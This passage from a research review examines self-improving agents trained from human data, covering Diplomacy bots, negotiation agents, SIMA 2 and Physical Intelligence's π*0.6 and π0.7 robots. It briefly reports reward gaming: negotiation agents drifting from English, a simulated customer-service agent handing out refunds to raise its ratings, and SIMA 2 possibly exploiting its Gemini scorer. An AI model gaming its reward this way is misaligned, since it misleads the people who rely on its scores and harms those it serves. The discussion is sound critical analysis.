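| DNVI | Human-trained start only | 15% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

Each score among people rests on 50 games and has a standard error of three or four points. The researchers accept that the scores are too uncertain to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much harder to explain by luck. DORA still scored about what an average player would among people, so its conventions did not ruin its play, but the same method had beaten the best human players when there was nobody to cooperate with.

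The best indication of what the penalty contributed comes from DNVI, which started from human play but had no penalty. In games among programs, it scored barely half as much as Diplodocus. Its network also became less accurate at predicting real players' moves as it trained, while Diplodocus-High's stayed accurate. As in StarCraft, the influence of the human starting point faded unless something maintained it.

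### Negotiation: when English is only a means

Language is also a convention, and agents can gradually lose it through practice in the same way. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Lewis and colleagues at Facebook, trained agents to bargain in English over how to divide a set of objects. The agents first imitated negotiations between people, then practised by reinforcement learning, rewarded according to the value of the objects they obtained. This practice made them much better negotiators than imitation alone did.

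However, if both agents learned during practice, their messages drifted away from human language. The reward depended only on the deal, so the agents could use any string of words that drew a useful response from the other. The researchers prevented most of this drift by letting only one agent learn and keeping its partner as a fixed copy of the human-trained model. They also alternated reinforcement learning with further imitation of the human dialogues. They left the problem of making the wording more varied without diverging from human language to future work.

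Later researchers looked for remedies that let both agents learn. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one agent translate French into English and another translate that English into German, with a reward for good German. The English deteriorated. Scoring it with a separate language model kept it grammatical, but its meaning could still be wrong. Requiring the English to match a picture of the scene helped preserve the meaning, and the two constraints together worked best.

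In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copy the agent, let the copy practise, and then train the original to imitate the copy's messages. Each cycle passes on only what a fresh learner can pick up from examples, which favours regular language over odd habits. Training on this self-generated data reduced the drift that direct reinforcement learning had caused.

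### Will experience outgrow human data?

David Silver, the first author of both AlphaGo papers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalize from successes like these in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that agents will come to learn mostly from their own interactions, which will provide far more data than the human data used today.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that copying people can make a system competent at many things but cannot lead it to discoveries that nobody has made. They believe that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong agent. The data that replaces it has to improve along with the agent, they argue, because a strong agent will outgrow any fixed method of generating examples. The agent's own experience meets this requirement, since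 a better player produces better games. They give the recent example of AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more while a proof-checking system verified its work.

They also want the reward to come from the consequences of an action. If a person rates a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover a strategy that the person underestimates. A health assistant could instead learn from its user's resting heart rate, and a tutor from exam results.

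AlphaGo Zero strongly supports this argument. Its experience improved as it played better, it went beyond what people knew, and an expert who rated its moves in advance would presumably have rejected some of the best. The other games support a weaker version. AlphaStar and VPT also went far beyond their demonstrations through practice, but that practice needed a comparatively small amount of human data to work at all. Even AlphaProof began with human proofs. An agent can therefore get nearly all of its data from experience and still need the human part.

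Silver and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing agents did not progress from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended real-world problems. They expect new agents to do so because such agents can act on computers and in laboratories, where many signals could serve as rewards. But the conditions that made practice so productive in Go are rare outside games and formal mathematics.

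Go has exact rules, which let AlphaGo Zero examine 1,600 continuations before each move without playing any of them. A robot handling tape would need a model of how the tape bends and slips, and errors in that model would lead to errors in the search. Games can also be played much faster than physical trials can be run. The robot-testing system that Zhou and colleagues ran around the clock completed about 850 attempts in a day, and at that rate one station would need almost 16 years to match AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical trials are slow but see a benefit in the delay, because it may limit how fast AI improves itself.

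Diplomacy shows that exact rules, games that take little compute and an unambiguous score can still be insufficient if a program practises with the wrong partners. Silver and Sutton allow for this, since they count interaction with people as part of an agent's experience. A program that practised Diplomacy against people would presumably learn their conventions, but it could learn only as fast as people play, and the tournament with 62 players produced only 200 games.

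Knowing for certain who won may be the hardest condition to reproduce outside games. Silver and Sutton's list of real-world signals includes profit, sales and likes, all of which an agent can raise in ways that nobody wants. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, a customer-service agent learned from its ratings to hand out refunds. Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network should combine several signals into a reward, and that users' feedback should correct this network whenever the agent's behaviour begins to cause concern. The reward then comes from a trained model again, with errors that a policy can learn to exploit, and the correction comes only after someone has noticed the problem. Silver and Sutton compare this correction to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and say it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

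## Reports from large systems: SIMA 2, π*0.6 and RoboCat

Companies that build general-purpose agents have tried to make them improve through their own attempts, as game-playing programs have done, in open-ended video games and on real robots. In these settings, a person or a trained model usually has to judge the attempts. Several companies report large gains, but they often changed the data, the model and the training method together, which makes it harder than in a small experiment to tell how much the agent's own attempts contributed.

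### RoboCat, an early loop

RoboCat (Bousmalis, Vezzani et al., 2023) was an early attempt by Google DeepMind to train a general robot model partly on self-generated data. A single network controlled several kinds of robot arm. To add a task, the developers fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations. The copy then practised the task about 10,000 times on average, and the developers trained a new general model on the old data, the new demonstrations and the recordings of this practice.

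RoboCat learned by imitation at every stage. It was given its goal as a picture of the desired result, so the last image of a recording could serve as that recording's goal, whatever the robot had been trying to do. This is a form of relabelling, as in the work of Singh and colleagues.

After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations per task, an early version of RoboCat succeeded in 36% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks. A later version more than doubled that rate on the same tasks. Its additional training data included self-generated data, but also a wider variety of tasks and their human demonstrations, so the improvement doesn't show how much the self-generated data contributed.

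### SIMA 2 before it practised alone

SIMA 2's developers started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Gemini, and trained it by behaviour cloning, mainly on recordings of people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments. In some sessions one person gave live instructions while another played, so that each instruction came before the actions it described. The developers also included some of Gemini's original non-game training data to preserve its other abilities. The agent then practised in the same environments by reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that people had suggested and a program could check.

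Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and the more capable Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. SIMA 2, which had this training, came close to human success rates on similar tasks. As in StarCraft and Minecraft, human examples made the agent good enough that practice could produce successes to learn from.

### Practice in an unfamiliar game

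ASKA is a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. The developers had left it out of all SIMA 2's earlier training. To measure improvement, they first had the agent practise a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening a workshop's menu. Gemini scored each attempt out of 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts before trying again.

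SIMA 2 initially reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

*SIMA 2* does not specify how the agent learned from the scores. The agent could have been trained to copy only the high-scoring attempts, or trained with reinforcement learning, which could have used the low-scoring ones too. The paper also doesn't specify whether human gameplay from the other games stayed in the training mixture during these rounds. The result shows that this kind of loop can work, but it can't help a developer choose between filtered behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning, or decide how much human data to keep.

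### The scorer as teacher and examiner

The developers used the same Gemini scorer to train the agent and to measure its improvement, so the reported score would rise even if the agent had only learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, as with the roll of tape that leans against the hook. They reduced this risk by calibrating the scorer against human preferences, but they used a small set of trajectories, which can't show whether the scorer stayed accurate as the policy changed.

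The comparison with human players is also biased in the agent's favour. The scorer rewarded finishing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. SIMA 2 had practised for several rounds under this scoring, and the human players had not. Someone who looked around the village before picking berries could score lower than an agent that walked straight to the bush, even though both picked the berries. SIMA 2's higher average is therefore weak evidence that it had become better at ASKA than experienced players.

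The developers had already written programs that test success in ASKA more independently, for example by reading text on the screen. They used these programs to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor, SIMA 1, before any practice in the game. *SIMA 2* reports no scores from the programs after practice.

Progress through the game is better evidence. For this test, the second Gemini model proposed practice tasks that concentrated on skills that help a player advance. The agent initially struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, for example, but learned to use it after focused practice. A person then instructed the agent through the early stages of a new game. The practised agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

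To get a shelter in ASKA, an agent has to gather the materials and build it, so it can't succeed just by looking good on video. But a person chose the steps, so the test measured how well the agent followed instructions rather than how well it could plan, and the result may depend partly on how skilfully that person gave the instructions. The test also had no comparison agent trained on human play of ASKA.

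### Transfer between generated worlds

The developers repeated the loop in Genie 3, a neural network that generates interactive, photorealistic scenes from a text description or an image. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, mostly on finding something and walking to it, such as a lollipop in a candy shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It had not practised in natural scenes, but its scores also rose on most of the test tasks there, such as walking to a red mushroom.

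The agent also improved in forests and fields, which memorising the urban scenes can't explain, so it probably learned something general about searching and navigating. But the same kind of scorer produced both sets of results, and a habit that earned high scores without improving performance could transfer as easily as a real skill. For example, if the scorer gave credit whenever the target filled the middle of the screen, the agent might learn to stop and face objects from a distance in both kinds of scene. Ratings from people who took no part in the training would show whether the agent had learned a real skill or a habit like this.

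### What gameplay training cost

*SIMA 2* also measured forgetting by testing abilities that Gemini had before it learned to play games. The table shows the change in each score relative to the original model.

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

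The developers describe these losses as minor or modest, and they are small compared with those of some robot models, which lost the ability to hold a conversation after training only on actions. Still, losing a quarter of the mathematics score is a large drop, especially when the training mixture included some of the original data. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the loss in coding and slightly increased the loss in science, but it recovered some of the mathematics score. Part of that recovery may be due to chance, because an AIME exam has only 15 questions.

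In mathematics and science, most of the damage came from the supervised stage, in which the agent mainly imitated people. Forgetting is therefore not unique to self-generated data, and using more demonstrations instead of practice would not necessarily prevent it. All these tests came before the practice in ASKA, and nobody reported the same scores afterwards, so the effect of the self-improvement loop on Gemini's other abilities is unknown.

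### How π*0.6 learns from good and bad moments

π*0.6 works on real robots and relies on people to judge success. It begins with a model that has trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. Amin and colleagues then specialise it in one task at a time, using a method they call RECAP. Its central idea is advantage conditioning.

The procedure for a task such as folding a shirt has seven steps:

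1. The developers fine-tune the pretrained model on human demonstrations of the task, labelling every action as positive.
2. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
3. A value function learns from all the demonstrations and attempts so far to predict the remaining score.
4. The system calculates the advantage of each recorded action by looking 50 steps ahead, which is one second of movement.
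5. Actions with an advantage above the threshold receive a positive label and the rest a negative one. Human corrections always receive a positive label.
6. A new policy, starting from the pretrained model, trains on all the data by supervised learning. The system hides the label from it 30% of the time.
7. The robot runs with the positive label, and the developers may repeat the process from step 2.

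If r is the reward at each step, o the robot's observation and V the value function's prediction, the advantage in step 4 is

A = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊₄₉ + V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ).

Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, so a second of movement has a positive advantage only if it reduces the predicted number of steps to success by more than 50.

Hiding the label some of the time teaches the network two things: how the recordings behave overall, and how they behave in their better moments. The improved policy combines them:

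π̂(a|o) ∝ π(a|o) × [π(a|o, positive) / π(a|o)]^β.

Here π(a|o) is the probability of action a across all the recordings, and the fraction is the action's frequency among positive actions divided by its frequency overall. When β is 1, the formula reduces to π(a|o, positive), so the operator only has to supply the positive label.

Suppose the robot can fold a sleeve in two ways. The quick fold makes up 20% of the recordings and is labelled positive 80% of the time. The slow fold makes up the other 80% and is labelled positive 30% of the time. Quick positive folds are then 16% of all folds and slow positive folds are 24%, so the quick fold accounts for 40% of the positive examples. A policy conditioned on the positive label will use the quick fold 40% of the time, twice as often as in the recordings. Setting β to 2 would raise this to 64%.

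A stricter threshold has a similar effect. If only 35% of quick folds and 3.75% of slow ones earned a positive label, quick folds would make up 70% of the positive examples. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive. They prefer this to a large β, which can push the robot towards extreme, overly aggressive movements.

Russo's formula for copying successes has the same structure, but it uses the chance of eventual success instead of the chance of a positive label. Advantage conditioning and copying successes therefore share a limit, because neither can introduce an action that never appears in the recordings. In advantage conditioning, such actions come mainly from human corrections. Otherwise, the robot explores only through the natural variation in its own behaviour, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge is a simple approach.

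### Results on laundry, coffee and boxes

The table shows the data Amin and colleagues collected for each task after the initial demonstrations, and how the final policy compared with the one trained only on those demonstrations.

| Task | New data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts | Throughput up by 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 autonomous attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
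| Making espresso | 414 autonomous attempts, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled |

Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In a separate demonstration of reliability, the robot made espresso for 13 hours. This performance is good enough to be useful, and the tasks, which involve liquids, cloth and cardboard, are much harder than hanging up a roll of tape.

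The two tasks with the biggest gains also used many human corrections. More than half of the new espresso attempts included one. The doubling therefore reflects both practice and human correction, and the corrections may account for much of it. The box task is even less clear, because an appendix describes the 600 autonomous attempts in each round as demonstrations. Throughput on boxes also fell after the first round, then doubled after the second, so a developer who stopped after one round might have concluded that practice was harmful.

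The T-shirt task gives the clearest evidence for autonomous practice, since the robot received no corrections. The first round raised its success rate to over 90%, and the second mainly made it faster. Imitation had produced a policy that usually succeeded but worked slowly, so the developers raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as positive. As the robot approached an expert operator's speed, people found it hard to make useful corrections. Practice could still make it faster, because the value function could identify which of the robot's own movements saved time.

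Another experiment tested whether the method could remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the policy trained on demonstrations often left it facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this involved no human corrections or extra demonstrations, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones. The experiment shows that the whole method can remove a known fault, but until the developers resolve this contradiction, it is not good evidence that a robot can do so from its own attempts alone.

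### Comparison with other learning rules

Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the T-shirt data with two established methods. Advantage-weighted regression weights each action it imitates by an exponential of the action's advantage, so bad actions have little influence, much as in filtered behaviour cloning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, limits how far the policy can move in each update. Neither method improved much on the demonstration-trained policy. The policy trained with advantage-weighted regression succeeded fairly often but was slow, while PPO was stable only when the developers allowed very small changes to the policy.

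All three methods used the same robot data but started from different models. The policy with advantage conditioning had already learned to use the advantage labels during pretraining, while the other two started from a model trained by ordinary imitation. Some of the advantage-conditioned policy's lead could come from that earlier training. PPO also had to learn from stored data here, although it normally learns from fresh attempts after every few updates. The comparison is good evidence that advantage conditioning suits this system, but it doesn't show that advantage conditioning is a better learning rule in general, especially since it did not beat plain cloning in the chess study, which left out the special pretraining.

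The method still needs a lot of human work. People demonstrate the task, reset the scene, judge each attempt on several measures of quality and intervene when the robot gets into trouble. Amin and colleagues suggest that other models could eventually take over some of this work. They do not report how many hours people spent on it.

### Why each round restarts

To avoid drift, Amin and colleagues restart both the policy and the value function from the pretrained model in every round. After five rounds, each has therefore been fine-tuned only once, rather than five times in succession.

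If the second policy fitted its data badly and started to jerk the robot's wrist at the end of each fold, a policy trained further from its weights would start with the same jerk. A restarted policy would be exposed to it only through the second policy's recordings, where the jerk would be a small part of the data and might be labelled negative.

Restarting has another advantage because the labels change between rounds. After each round, the system retrains the value function and recalculates the labels on all the data. A movement that looked quick in the first round may look slow once the robot has collected better attempts. The next policy can learn to treat that movement as a bad example without first having to unlearn it.

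Restarting requires more training because each new policy must learn from the whole collection again. If each round adds a batch of the same size, training five policies from scratch means processing 15 batches in total (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), while continuing from the previous policy and training only on new data would mean processing five.

There is little evidence for restarting. Amin and colleagues published no comparison with continued training, and none of their experiments ran for more than two rounds, which leaves little time for drift to build up. They also tested each specialist only on its own task and did not count how many different ways it performed that task, so forgetting and narrowing could have gone unnoticed. Controlled experiments do support freezing the cloned network and rewarding diversity, though mostly in simulation.

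### From specialists back to a general model

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a new general model trained partly on recordings of the specialists' practice, the same approach RoboCat used. The training data also included human demonstrations, corrections, videos of people, and both successful and failed attempts by other earlier models.

π0.7 extends the idea of the positive label. Each recording comes with its duration and a human rating of its quality from 1 to 5, and people also mark the stretches in which the robot made a mistake. During use, the developers request a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a duration near the fast end of the recorded range. They don't train the model further for the individual task. It matched the success rates of the π*0.6 specialists and was faster than them at folding varied laundry and assembling boxes. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7*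 (2026), a shorter account of the project, the company credits this to distilling the experience that the specialists gained in training.

An experiment supports that explanation. Ai and colleagues trained a second version of π0.7 without any autonomous recordings from tests of earlier models, including those made during the specialists' training. It did worse on all the π*0.6 tasks, mainly in speed. A third version, which kept the recordings but lacked the labels for speed, quality and mistakes, also did worse. The robots' attempts were therefore useful even alongside a very large human dataset, and the labels helped the model learn from those attempts.

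But removing recordings also makes the dataset smaller. Ai and colleagues did not replace the missing attempts with the same number of new demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two would have been the better use of effort. They also removed the attempts of many policies at once, and the specialists' successes were probably more useful than the rest.

Another experiment, which used only human demonstrations of laundry folding, shows the value of the labels more clearly. The researchers ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. With labels, the model kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average demonstration got worse, while adding the poorer demonstrations without labels could make the model worse. A robot's own attempts also vary in quality, so the result suggests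 that developers can keep old attempts from weaker policies as long as the labels identify them.

π0.7 can also learn from practice that a person guides with words. In one test, someone talked the robot through an unfamiliar task, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, one step at a time. The developers then trained a higher-level model to give those instructions itself. The resulting system performed about as well as it had with live coaching, and nobody had to steer the arms. The robot supplied the movements here, but a person supplied the sequence of steps that the higher-level model learned to copy.

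### Gemini Robotics 2 and other recent systems

Google DeepMind's newest robot models offer much less evidence about self-training. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces models that control entire humanoid robots, and a smaller one that runs on the robot's own computer, but doesn't mention training on the robots' own attempts. It emphasises learning from few examples instead. The smaller model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples.

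The model card for the smaller model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes its training data only as images, text, and robot sensor and action data, a description that fits recordings of both human-controlled robots and autonomous practice. The card also reports that success on one new robot rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as the hours of data per task increased, but it doesn't specify who or what produced the additional data. These documents therefore don't show whether Gemini Robotics 2 learned from its own experience.

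In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method for fast reinforcement learning on precise tasks, in which the robot learns during practice rather than after a large batch of attempts. Since October, outside developers with access to a test version of the company's service have been able to upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots. Independent groups could use this access to run some of the comparisons missing from the company's reports.

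### The comparisons that are missing

An agent that practises can improve for reasons other than the practice. A matched control tests for this by giving a second agent the same treatment except for one ingredient. The table lists other possible explanations for the gains in these reports, with a control that would test each one.

| Possible explanation | Matched control |
|---|---|
| The policy simply trained for longer | The same number of extra updates on the original demonstrations |
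| Human corrections caused the gain | Training on the demonstrations and corrections, without the autonomous attempts |
| Any selection of good attempts would do | Filtered behaviour cloning on the same attempts, from the same pretrained model |
| The agent learned the scorer's preferences | Ratings from people or programs that took no part in training |
| One training run was lucky | Several runs of both methods |
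| New data of any kind would have helped | New demonstrations that took the same amount of human time |

The last control matters most to someone deciding how to spend a limited budget, and none of these reports includes it. In the T-shirt experiment, each attempt could last up to 200 seconds, so 600 attempts took at most about 33 robot hours, or a little over eight hours on four robots. If one person supervised all four, they could have used that time to record about 150 demonstrations of the same length instead. A fair test would be to train another policy on those demonstrations and compare its throughput with that of the policy trained on its own attempts.

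On this task, practice would have a good chance of improving the policy more than additional demonstrations would. The existing demonstrations had produced a policy that usually succeeded but was slow, and more demonstrations at the same pace would probably not have made it much faster. The espresso result is harder to predict because people had contributed corrections in 429 attempts, and spending that time on complete demonstrations might have helped as much.
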